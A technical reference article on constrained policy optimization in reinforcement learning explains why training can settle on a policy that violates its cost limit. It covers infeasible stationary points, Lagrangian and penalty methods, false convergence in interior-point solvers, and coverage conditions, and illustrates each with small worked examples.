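# When constrained policy optimization converges to a policy that violates its constraints

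## What does it mean to converge to a policy that breaks its constraints?

Constrained policy optimization is a family of methods for training a decision-making system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured cost under a fixed limit. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The limit might cap a robot's collisions or the share of unsafe responses from a language model. Training can settle on a policy that exceeds the limit even though acceptable policies exist elsewhere. At that policy, the gradient of the cost, which guides each update, gives no direction that would lower the cost. Optimization theory calls this an infeasible stationary point.

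### Reward, cost and the limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving stays profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues against fixed penalties, because an agent that loses 100 points per collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or if the penalty has the wrong scale.

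The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next state, a distribution of starting states, and a reward and a cost for each step. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters. Each policy has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

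J_r(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_c(θ) = E[k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + …]

Here r and k are the reward and the cost at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to maximize J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, allows several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and a problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists.

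Optimization theory writes the same task in a more general form:

minimize f(x) subject to c_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

Here x is the parameters θ, f is the negative of the reward, f(θ) = −J_r(θ), and the constraint function c is the cost minus its limit, c(θ) = J_c(θ) − d. When c is positive, it is the amount by which the car exceeds its collision limit.

### Gradients, multipliers and the tests for an optimum

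The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f in each parameter, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers f. A point where the gradient is zero, and so gives no direction to move in, is called a stationary point. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, but a stationary point of a nonconvex function may be a poor local minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum. When the policy is a neural network, J_r and J_c are in general nonconvex functions of θ.

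The usual way to handle a limit is the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λc(x),

in which the multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the price of a violation. Training alternates between a gradient step that lowers L in x and an update of the multiplier, λ ← max{λ + ηc(x), 0}, where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while c(x) is positive and falls when there is room to spare. In the car example, λ is the fine. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe this as a dominant method in constrained deep learning. It adds almost nothing to the expense of a training run, since there are far fewer multipliers than model parameters.

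The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the usual first-order test for a constrained optimum, meaning a test that uses gradients but not curvature:

∇f(x) + λ∇c(x) = 0, c(x) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λc(x) = 0.

At a KKT point, the constraint's gradient times its multiplier balances the objective's gradient, the point is feasible, and the multiplier is zero unless the constraint is exactly at its limit. With several constraints, each adds its own term λ_i∇c_i(x) to the balance.

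Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, consider the one-dimensional problem of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the feasible points run from 0 to π/6, and the best of them is π/6 because cos x falls as x grows. The objective has slope −0.5 there and the constraint has slope 0.866, so a multiplier of about 0.577 balances the two and π/6 satisfies the KKT conditions.

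The Fritz John conditions are a looser version of the test, with a second multiplier ρ on the objective:

ρ∇f(x) + λ∇c(x) = 0, with ρ, λ ≥ 0 and not both zero.

The requirements on c(x) and λc(x) stay the same. If ρ is positive, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions again. If ρ is zero, the objective drops out and the equation involves only the constraints. This can happen at a true optimum. If the task is to minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible point is 0, where the constraint has zero slope, so no multiplier can balance the objective's slope of 1.

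### The infeasible stationary point

A single number can record how far a point is from satisfying all its constraints. The violation measure adds up the positive parts:

v(x) = max{c₁(x), 0} + … + max{cₘ(x), 0}.

The violation measure v(x) sums the constraint violations at x, so it is zero exactly when x is feasible. If the problem also has equality constraints, the sum includes their absolute values. The measure has a kink wherever a constraint is at its limit, and may have no single gradient there. The Clarke subdifferential ∂v(x) is used instead. It is the set of limits of gradients from nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Where v is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

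Burke, Curtis and Wang (2014), in *A Sequential Quadratic Optimization Algorithm with Rapid Infeasibility Detection*, define an infeasible stationary point as a point x with

v(x) > 0 and 0 ∈ ∂v(x).

The point breaks at least one constraint, and first-order information shows no direction that would reduce the total violation. Written out for inequality constraints, the second condition requires weights that satisfy

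λ₁∇c₁(x) + … + λₘ∇cₘ(x) = 0,

where the weight is 1 for a violated constraint, 0 for a constraint with room to spare, and anything from 0 to 1 for a constraint exactly at its limit. This is the gradient equation of Fritz John with ρ = 0, but at a point that is not feasible. The objective plays no part in it.

With one cost limit, the definition reduces to J_c(θ) > d and ∇J_c(θ) = 0. The car collides too often, and to first order no small change to the network's parameters alters its collision rate. With two limits, v can also be stationary when neither cost's gradient is zero. Suppose the car must also keep its red-light offences under a limit and currently breaks both limits. The two gradients may be equal and opposite, so that any small change that reduces collisions increases offences at the same rate.

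The cosine problem also has such a point at x = π/2, the right-hand end of its range. The constraint function there is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which violates the constraint, and the slope of sin x is zero. The objective pushes x to the right, against the edge of the range. No finite multiplier can push x back, because it multiplies a slope of zero. A gradient method that starts at π/2 stays there, although a third of the range is feasible.

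This example also shows that a point can be stationary even where the violation is at its maximum, as it is at π/2. A step of size t to the left reduces the violation by about t²/2, but the gradient doesn't capture this reduction because it is second order in t. The same step worsens the objective by about t. A local minimum of v above zero is worse, since no small step from it reduces the violation.

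For equality constraints, c(x) = 0, many authors measure violation by the squared norm, φ(x) = ½‖c(x)‖². Its gradient is J(x)ᵀc(x), where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual constraints. Berahas, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimistic Noise-Aware Sequential Quadratic Programming for Equality Constrained Optimization with Rank-Deficient Jacobians*, accordingly call x an infeasible stationary point if

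c(x) ≠ 0 and J(x)ᵀc(x) = 0.

The product can be zero only where the constraint gradients are linearly dependent, which is what "rank-deficient" in the title refers to. The squared norm weights each gradient by the size of its violation, while v weights all violated constraints equally. A point that violates several constraints can therefore be stationary under one measure but not the other, which cannot happen with a single constraint.

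The distinction also applies to approximate solutions, which are all that training with noisy data can deliver. *MoSSP* (Li, Cui and Wang, 2026) defines two kinds of output for a stochastic algorithm. An approximate KKT point must have a tiny expected squared violation, while a merely stationary point only needs a tiny J(x)ᵀc(x), so its violation may be large. The distinction matters even when feasible points exist, as the paper assumes they do. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) bounds the parameters, so its stationary points also include those where the boundary of the search region blocks further progress.

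### Four other ways to finish above the limit

A trained policy may have J_c above d because it is at an infeasible stationary point, but four other causes can produce the same value in the training log.

The limit may be impossible to meet, as when a car is required to have zero collisions but other drivers sometimes run into it. Dai and Zhang (2020), in *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation*, give a minimal example in which x₁ + x₂ must be at most 1 and also at least 2. The squared violation is smallest on the line x₁ + x₂ = 3/2, so every point on that line is an infeasible stationary point. When the constraints are convex, v is convex too, so a stationary point with v above zero proves that no feasible point exists. In nonconvex problems, as Dai and Zhang point out, an algorithm may locally minimize the violation even though feasible points exist elsewhere, so proving that a problem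 is infeasible has many of the difficulties of global optimization. For the convex CMDP formulation in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the iterates diverge at a steady rate when the problem is infeasible, and that rate gives the smallest shift of the constraints that would make it feasible.

Training may also oscillate. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit d, so it can be too high by the time the cost falls to d. The cost then drops well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and optimizing the reward pushes the cost above the limit again. *CSPO* (2026) illustrates the overshoot with a run that starts from an infeasible policy, and proposes a correction. A run stopped at an arbitrary step may violate the constraint, even though the policy is still changing and a direction that lowers the cost is available. In the cosine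 problem, plain Lagrangian updates never settle. Ramirez and colleagues damped the multiplier with an update that responds to the latest change in the violation as well as its size, and recovered the right answer at every limit they tested.

A third cause is that the penalty for violations is too small. A fixed penalty can be set too low, and a multiplier with a cap becomes a fixed penalty once it reaches the cap. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and the 14 smallest left the average near 50%, reaching 54% at best. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen runs reached the target, but the five with the smallest step sizes missed it because the multiplier grew too slowly for the length of the run. In all these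 failures, a larger penalty or a longer run would have moved the model. At an infeasible stationary point, a larger penalty has no effect because it multiplies a gradient of zero. The two causes can coincide. In the cosine problem, any fixed penalty coefficient below 1 puts the minimum at π/2, which is also the point where no penalty can move the model.

Finally, the training procedure may estimate the cost incorrectly. Many algorithms rely on a cost critic, a second network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) compared the critics' predictions with the true discounted costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for CPO and for a Lagrangian method with damped multipliers. The predictions were consistently too low for both methods. The paper attributes this to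 a selection effect. Noise makes some estimates too low and others too high, and an update that favors the actions with the lowest estimated cost picks out the underestimates. The algorithm then treats unsafe actions as safe, even when a safe policy exists.

Even without noise, a policy can also break its constraint because the limit and the cost are measured on different scales. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted total per episode, while the theory uses discounted sums, and that the limit must be on the same scale as J_c. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps. The undiscounted total is 50, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is about 5. If the task limits the undiscounted total to 25, the policy incurs twice the allowed cost, yet it appears to satisfy the constraint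 when the discounted total is compared with 25.

### Why the failure is silent

Classical solvers test for infeasible stationarity and report it when they stop, but most training code for neural networks has no such test. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022), in *NCVX*, observed that deep learning frameworks did not support constraints and that specialized methods usually stop at an ad hoc iteration limit. Add-on libraries such as Cooper and TFCO now supply the Lagrangian updates, but these updates do not determine when training should stop.

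A run that has reached an infeasible stationary point can therefore look like a successful one. The reward and cost curves flatten, and with a fixed or capped multiplier the loss flattens too. The program completes its steps, saves the parameters and exits normally, and people notice the violation only when they compare the final cost with the limit. An uncapped multiplier, however, keeps rising as long as the cost stays above d. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful sign that the constraint cannot be satisfied, but the multiplier grows in the same way when feasible policies exist and training has failed to reach them.

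## How does an optimizer get stuck at a violating policy?

A gradient method can stop at a violating policy because every small change would increase the violation. A one-parameter decision problem, constructed for this reference, shows how this happens and why higher penalties do not help. A method can also stop because its steps shrink to zero, even though some direction would still lower the violation. This is called false convergence, and its best-known example comes from the literature on interior-point solvers.

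### A policy that acts twice

Suppose a program saves a file and later loads it, each time in format a or format b. It always loses the data if the two formats differ, never if it uses format a both times, and in 40% of cases if it uses format b both times. Format b is faster, so each use of it earns a reward of 0.5. The policy has no access to its first choice or the current step, so it picks format a with the same probability p both times. The program may lose data in at most 20% of episodes, so the cost limit is d = 0.2.

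The pair aa occurs with probability p², the pair bb with probability (1 − p)², and a mismatch with probability 2p(1 − p). Their costs are 0, 0.4 and 1. Without discounting, the expected cost and reward are

J_c(p) = 2p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p)² = 0.4 + 1.2p − 1.6p²

J_r(p) = 1 − p.

The cost equals the limit at p ≈ 0.890 and stays below it from there to p = 1. The problem is therefore feasible, and its best feasible policy has p ≈ 0.890 and a reward of about 0.110.

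| p | Cost J_c | Slope of the cost | Reward J_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.20 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.88 | 0.900 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | −1.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.890 | 0.200 | −1.65 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |

The cost peaks at p = 0.375. Gradient descent on the cost from any point above the peak ends at p = 1, where the program never loses data. From any point below the peak, it ends at p = 0, where the cost is 0.4, twice the limit. The slope at p = 0 is 1.2, so a lower p would reduce the cost further, but a probability cannot be negative. Within the allowed range, p = 0 is an infeasible stationary point and a local minimum of the violation. A single jump from there would have to go beyond p = 0.75 to lower the cost and reach about 0.890 to meet the limit.

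The slope at p = 0 is positive because replacing one b with an a raises the cost from 0.4 to 1. Replacing both would lower the cost to 0, but a small p almost never produces two a's in the same episode. At p = 0.01, about 198 episodes in 10,000 contain a mismatch and only one contains aa. The probability of aa is second order in p, so it doesn't contribute to the gradient at p = 0.

Game theorists call this kind of forgetting absent-mindedness. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), a player is absent-minded if she forgets both her history and how many actions she has taken. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), absent-mindedness makes the payoff a polynomial of higher degree in the action probabilities. This is how the p² term arises here. The same paper notes that strategies a player cannot improve by deviating just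 once correspond to KKT points. Always choosing b is such a strategy, since a single deviation raises the cost and lowers the reward. The trap would disappear if the policy could depend on the first action and some episodes began just after an a.

### Raising the price of a violation

The Lagrangian puts a price λ on the violation. Written for maximization, it is

L(p, λ) = 1 − p − λ(0.2 + 1.2p − 1.6p²),

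and its slope in p is −1 − λ(1.2 − 3.2p). At p = 0 the slope is −1 − 1.2λ, which is negative for every λ ≥ 0. The policy p = 0 is therefore a local maximum of the Lagrangian at every price, and a higher price only makes the slope steeper in the wrong direction.

For any positive λ, the Lagrangian is a convex function of p, so its global maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The Lagrangian equals 1 − 0.2λ at p = 0 and 0.2λ at p = 1, so p = 1 is the global maximum once λ exceeds 2.5. An optimizer that searched the whole range would then switch to the safe policy. But a gradient method uses only the slope at its current point, and at p = 0 that slope still points away from p = 1.

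Dual ascent, the usual way to update the multiplier, does not change this. The violation at p = 0 is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so with a step size of 0.1 each update adds 0.02 to λ. λ reaches 2.5 after 125 updates and 20 after 1,000. By then the slope in p is −25, and the policy has not moved.

A higher price does help a policy that is not yet in the trap. The slope of the Lagrangian is positive wherever

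p > 0.375 + 0.3125/λ.

At λ = 2.5, gradient ascent leads to p = 1 from any starting point above 0.5. Raising λ to 10 lowers this threshold to about 0.406, but no value of λ lowers it below 0.375, where the cost peaks. For λ below 0.5, the slope is negative over the whole range, so ascent leads to p = 0 even from a feasible policy.

The result therefore depends on the relative speed of the two updates. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) update the policy on a faster timescale than the multiplier λ, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ. If λ starts at zero in the example and the policy moves much faster than λ, then p falls to 0 from any starting point before λ is large enough to stop it. Tessler and colleagues exclude such cases from their convergence proof by assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible, which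 is false at p = 0. Restarts can help because a run that started above the peak with a large enough λ would have ended at p = 1.

### Larger penalties and augmented Lagrangians

Other penalty methods replace the term λc(p) with a different function of the violation, where c(p) = J_c(p) − 0.2. A fixed penalty subtracts β·max{c(p), 0} from the reward, and a quadratic penalty subtracts (β/2)·max{c(p), 0}². The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For an equality constraint it has the form

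f(x) + λc(x) + (β/2)c(x)²,

to be minimized over x. For an inequality, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, the method minimizes a corresponding function and then updates the multiplier as in dual ascent, with β as the step size. If the multiplier stays at zero, only the penalty remains.

| Method | Slope at p = 0 when maximizing |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | −1 − 1.2β |
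| Lagrangian | −1 − 1.2λ |
| Quadratic penalty | −1 − 0.24β |
| Augmented Lagrangian | −1 − 1.2λ − 0.24β |

All four slopes are negative for any nonnegative λ and β. By the chain rule, each method uses the constraint only through its gradient, multiplied by a nonnegative weight. This weight can scale the cost's contribution to the step but cannot reverse it. At p = 0 the cost and reward gradients both push p down, so no choice of weights produces a step that increases p.

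The augmented Lagrangian leaves the trap at p = 0 in place, but it does fix a different problem in the example. The best feasible policy, p ≈ 0.890, is a KKT point with a multiplier of about 0.606. At that multiplier, the plain Lagrangian has a minimum there instead of a maximum, so gradient ascent moves away from this policy even when it starts close by. Adding a quadratic penalty with β above about 0.713 turns the point into a local maximum, which stabilizes the solution for runs that get near it.

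The general theory agrees with this. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints* (2021) describes possibly infeasible limit points as a drawback of all penalty-type methods in nonconvex problems. It also shows that such a limit point is at least stationary for the constraint violation. The argument is short when x is free to move in every direction. Each round of the method ends near a point where the objective's gradient and the constraint's gradient, weighted by the updated multiplier, cancel:

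∇f(x) + max{0, λ + βc(x)}∇c(x) = 0.

If we divide the stationarity condition by β and let β grow without bound while λ stays bounded, the objective and multiplier terms vanish, leaving max{0, c(x)}∇c(x) = 0. So either the constraint holds or its gradient is zero. In the example, the optimizer gets stuck at the boundary p = 0 rather than at a point where the gradient is zero.

A solver typically raises the penalty parameter β when the violation has not shrunk enough. In a trap the violation never shrinks, so β grows without limit. *Augmented Lagrangian methods with telescopic subproblems for MPCCs and cardinality constraints* (2026), which treats problems with complementarity and sparsity constraints, proves for its own method that a limit point can be infeasible only if the penalty parameters grow without limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-improved Inexact Augmented Lagrangian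 Method for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization*, warn that a stationary point of the augmented Lagrangian may be far from feasible even when the penalty is large. They add a regularity condition to exclude this. Like Deng and colleagues, they note that without some condition on nonconvex constraints, a method may not even achieve feasibility.

Large multipliers also cause numerical trouble. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) considers a Lagrangian that penalizes every unsafe state. Its gradients grow in proportion to the multiplier λ. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ keeps the gradients bounded, but the objective's share of them then shrinks toward zero as λ grows. In the two-action example, the rescaled slope at p = 0 starts at −1 and approaches −1.2, the slope from the cost alone.

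The method of So and Fan replaces the multiplier with a budget z for the objective and minimizes the larger of c(x) and f(x) − z. This keeps the gradients at a steady scale, and they report more stable training. But a policy at p = 0 would still be stuck. With f(p) = p − 1, both c(p) and f(p) − z increase as p rises from 0, so the larger of them also increases for any z.

### Vanishing gradients near certainty

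A neural network policy does not normally store a probability directly. It computes a number θ, called a logit, and converts it into a probability by

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

This removes the boundary, since θ can take any value and p never quite reaches 0 or 1. It also multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p). The slope of the cost with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(1.2 − 3.2p),

which is about 0.012 at p = 0.01 and 0.0012 at p = 0.001. As θ falls, the gradient approaches zero while the cost approaches 0.4. The run drifts toward an infeasible stationary point that it never exactly reaches, and on a training curve the drift soon looks like convergence.

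Researchers have studied this flattening mostly in problems without constraints. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) call a policy saturated when it puts nearly all its probability on poor actions. A policy can become saturated through bad initialization or a sudden change in the environment after training has converged, and recovering with standard estimators then takes many updates. Language models show a similar effect. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model whose answers end in success, an acceptable fallback or an error. If an outcome has probability p_o, the size of the policy gradient is at most G(1 − p_o), where G bounds the gradients associated with each outcome. A model that produces the same outcome 99% of the time therefore has a gradient of at most G/100, even if that outcome is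 an error.

Saturation alone makes escape slow, but in the two-action example the gradient also has the wrong sign. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) found that ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long to leave a nearly deterministic, suboptimal policy, though it eventually converges. The paper's method speeds up escape by weighting each term of the gradient by how much better than average the action is and how improbable it was. The analysis relies on some action being better than the one the policy currently favors. At p = 0 no such action exists, because taking a once has a higher cost and a lower reward than taking b.

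The small gradient still slows learning after someone has corrected the underlying problem. Suppose a change to the costs reverses the slope at p = 0.001, so the gradient is now p(1 − p) in the right direction. With a step size of 0.1, the policy would need about 10,000 updates to reach p = 0.5. A team that tested the correction for only a few hundred updates could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

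### False convergence

A method can also stop at a violating point that is not a trap. Wächter and Biegler (2000) showed this in *Failure of global convergence for a class of interior point methods* with a small family of problems. One member has a single variable x and the constraints

x² − 1 ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0.

Together the constraints require x ≥ 1. The objective can be any function, since the argument does not depend on it. The run starts at a negative x.

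An interior-point method rewrites each inequality as an equation with an extra variable, called a slack, that must stay positive:

x² − 1 − s₁ = 0 and x − 0.5 − s₂ = 0, with s₁, s₂ > 0.

The starting values may not satisfy the equations, and the method corrects them gradually. At each iteration it replaces the curve x² with its tangent and solves the resulting linear equations for the changes Δx, Δs₁ and Δs₂. If the full step would make a slack negative, the method takes only a fraction α of it.

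At x = −2, the linear equations conflict with the requirement that both slacks stay positive. The first gives s₁ + Δs₁ = 3 − 4Δx, which is positive only if Δx is below 0.75. The second gives s₂ + Δs₂ = Δx − 2.5, which is positive only if Δx is above 2.5. No full step can satisfy both conditions, so the method must shorten the step. *Relations between divergence of multipliers and convergence to infeasible points* (Sporre and Forsgren, 2002) shows that the same conflict arises at every negative x. If s₁ starts no larger than x² − 1, shortened steps cannot move x past −1 either, because s₁ stays positive only if the new x is to the left of (x² + 1)/(2x), where the tangent reaches zero. For negative x, that point is never to the right of −1.

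Sporre and Forsgren report that in practice both slacks quickly fall to zero and x settles at a negative value that depends on the starting point. The step length shrinks to zero because the full step would still make the slacks negative, but the computed direction does not shrink to zero. Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000) observed this in *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming* with an earlier version of their solver LOQO, on a variant whose second constraint is x ≥ 1. Starting from x = −2, the solver jammed after 10 iterations at x = −1.127, with both slacks below 10⁻⁹, instead of reaching the solution at x = 1. When they changed the solver to reset very small slacks to larger values, it solved the problem in 21 iterations.

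The method stops where a small move would still reduce the violation, so it has not reached an infeasible stationary point. At any x below −1, the first constraint holds strictly and the second fails by 0.5 − x, so increasing x reduces the violation at a rate of 1. The squared violation, ½max{1 − x², 0}² + ½max{0.5 − x, 0}², falls continuously from the starting point to x = 1. Plain gradient descent on it with small steps would approach the feasible solution that the more sophisticated method misses.

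The problem is not degenerate either. Dai, Liu and Sun (2018), in *A primal-dual interior-point method capable of rapidly detecting infeasibility for nonlinear programs*, studied a version with x − 2 ≥ 0 as the second constraint. It has a unique solution, where the gradients of the constraints at their limits are linearly independent. They attribute the failure to shortening steps to keep the slacks positive. Their own method does not do this, and from x = −4 it reached the solution x = 2 in 16 iterations. Related failures occur outside this family. *On the Convergence of Newton Iterations to Non-Stationary Points* shows that Newton's method for systems of equations can stall where the Jacobian is singular, because of how the search direction interacts with the function that measures progress.

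Safe reinforcement learning seldom uses slack variables of this kind, but other rules can shrink its steps too early. If the step size halves at every update and the gradients stay bounded, the remaining steps cover only a limited total distance, and the policy may stop short of the feasible region. Tessler and colleagues' convergence result therefore requires step sizes whose sum is infinite.

### Diverging multipliers

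Sporre and Forsgren asked what happens to the multipliers during false convergence. An interior-point method tries to keep each product s_iλ_i equal to a small positive number μ, the barrier parameter. Linearizing this condition gives

s_iΔλ_i = μ − λ_i(s_i + Δs_i),

where Δλ_i is the change that the method computes for the multiplier. When the method jams, s_i + Δs_i stays below zero, so the right-hand side stays positive and does not shrink. The slack s_i on the left goes to zero, so Δλ_i must grow without limit. The computed change diverges, although the method applies a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

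They also proved that, under certain boundedness assumptions, the changes diverge in a direction for which the gradients of the constraints whose slacks vanish, weighted by the changes, cancel in the limit. At the stopping point x*, the two constraint gradients are 2x* and 1, so the changes approach the ratio 1 to −2x*, which is about 1 to 2.25 for x* = −1.127.

The cancellation resembles the condition for an infeasible stationary point but does not satisfy it. At x* = −1.127 the first constraint holds with a margin of 0.27, so the true condition would give it zero weight. The method gives it positive weight because its slack variable has fallen to zero despite that margin. Diverging multiplier changes therefore show that the solver is failing, but not whether it has reached an infeasible stationary point.

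In a different formulation, Sporre and Forsgren added a shift variable to each constraint and required the shifts to be zero. Their runs from suitable starting points converged to x = −1, with multiplier changes in the proportions 1 to 2, though they could not prove that this must happen. This point is a real trap because it is an infeasible stationary point for the summed violation v. The first constraint is exactly at its limit, the second fails by 1.5, and their gradients cancel when weighted by ½ and 1. The definition allows both weights, which are in the same proportions as the multiplier changes.

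Replacing the equations with a quadratic penalty helped in some cases. Sporre and Forsgren considered minimizing x subject to x² − 1 ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. They found that the penalized function has two minima while the penalty is weak, one at negative x and one at positive x. As the penalty grows, the minimum at negative x disappears and x jumps to the correct side. For other values of the constants 1 and 0.5, the minimum at negative x remains at every penalty level. The method then follows it to an infeasible point, and the multiplier changes diverge again.

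## Which decision problems contain such traps?

A feasible problem with finitely many states and actions has no infeasible stationary points if it meets three conditions. The policy must observe the full state and set its action probabilities separately for each state. The environment must have a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. Episodes must have some chance of starting in every state. If any condition fails, such points can appear.

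### One environment, fully observed

The cost is a complicated function of the policy's probabilities, but a simple function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records these frequencies and discounts later steps:

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …].

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. If k(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, the expected total cost is

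J_c = Σ ω(s, a)k(s, a) / (1 − γ),

which is linear in ω. The possible frequencies also obey linear equations, because the frequency of each state must match the flow into it:

Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)ω(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). As Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, recall, these frequencies form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides. In terms of ω, a CMDP is therefore a linear program.

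Gradient methods, however, update the policy rather than ω, and the problem is not convex in the policy. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small CMDP in which even the set of feasible policies is nonconvex.

The hidden convexity still rules out traps. Suppose π violates the limit and π* satisfies it. Mix their occupancy measures:

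ω_t = (1 − t)ω_π + tω_π*, for t from 0 to 1.

The polytope contains every such mixture, so each one corresponds to some policy, and the cost falls linearly from J_c(π) to J_c(π*) as t increases. Dividing ω_t(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy. If π visits every state, that total is positive for small t, so the policy moves smoothly away from π as t increases. The cost therefore has a negative slope in that direction, and π is not a stationary point of the cost.

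Gradient dominance puts a number on this. Let G(π) be the largest decrease in cost that the gradient at π predicts for a move to any other policy. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, state the property as

J_c(π) − min J_c ≤ G(π) / ((1 − γ) min μ),

where min μ is the smallest starting probability of any state. If G(π) is zero, π has the lowest possible cost. A policy that violates the limit in a feasible problem does not, so its G(π) must be positive.

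The constant arises because the gradient weights each state by how often π visits it, while the possible improvement weights it by how often the better policy does. Every policy spends at least a fraction (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time in s, so the better policy's weight is at most 1/((1 − γ)μ(s)) times π's. With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the constant is 10,000. For a policy that exceeds its limit by 0.1, the theorem then guarantees a predicted decrease of at least 0.00001. The theorem excludes traps, but it allows regions so flat that someone watching a training run could mistake them for traps.

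The conclusion also holds with several constraints. Under one transition model, a weighted sum of costs is itself a cost, so gradient dominance applies to it. Suppose π is a stationary point of the largest violation. Then π is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the most violated costs, and by gradient dominance it minimizes that average over all policies. No other policy can lower all of those costs at once, so none has a smaller maximum violation. Kitamura and colleagues proved this in 2026 with the same constant as for a single cost.

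The argument also applies to the summed violation v. In the earlier example, a car broke both its collision limit and its red-light limit, and the two gradients were equal and opposite. Under the three conditions, if the gradients cancel like this, no policy meets both limits.

The result extends to what Kitamura and colleagues call cost-robust problems, in which the designer is unsure of the cost function and limits the worst case over a set of candidates. They show that these problems are equivalent to minimizing a convex function of the occupancy measure, a class that also includes imitation learning and some forms of exploration.

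### Coverage in the two-action example

Coverage is the condition that every state has a positive probability of being a starting state. The file-format example shows why it matters. There the policy could not see its first action, and always choosing b was a trap. Now let the policy see that action. It has three probabilities to set: x for choosing a first, y for choosing a after an a, and z for choosing a after a b. The expected cost is

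J_c = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)(0.4 + 0.6z).

If the policy always chooses b, all three are zero. The slope of the cost is then 0.6 in x and z, and 0 in y. Raising x or z increases the cost, and raising y has no effect because the policy never reaches the state after an a. Always choosing b is therefore still an infeasible stationary point, even though the problem is now fully observable.

Suppose instead that 10% of training episodes begin just after action a and 10% just after action b. The slope of the cost in y, the probability of choosing a after a, becomes −0.1, so gradient descent on the cost starts to raise y. While z is zero, the slope in x is 0.8(0.6 − y). This slope turns negative once y exceeds 0.6, and gradient descent then raises x as well. With a step size of 0.1, y passes 0.6 after 60 updates. If only 1% of episodes began just after a, this would take 600 updates.

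A multiplier can now also enforce the constraint. After a first *a*, the benefit of choosing *a* again outweighs the lost reward once λ exceeds 0.5. When the policy has learned to follow *a* with *a*, choosing *a* first is also worth the lost reward once λ exceeds 2.5. In the original example, no value of λ had this effect at p = 0.

Coverage does not help a policy that cannot observe its first action. With the same mix of starting states, the slope of its cost at p = 0 is 0.96 − 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.92, still positive. Raising p lowers the cost in episodes that begin after action a, but the same p also applies to ordinary episodes, where a single a causes a mismatch.

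A simulator can usually start an episode in any state, but a physical system often can't. Some algorithms depend less on being able to choose the starting state. Natural policy gradient, which Ding and colleagues analyze, rescales the gradient so that how often a state is visited cancels out of that state's update when each state has its own parameters.

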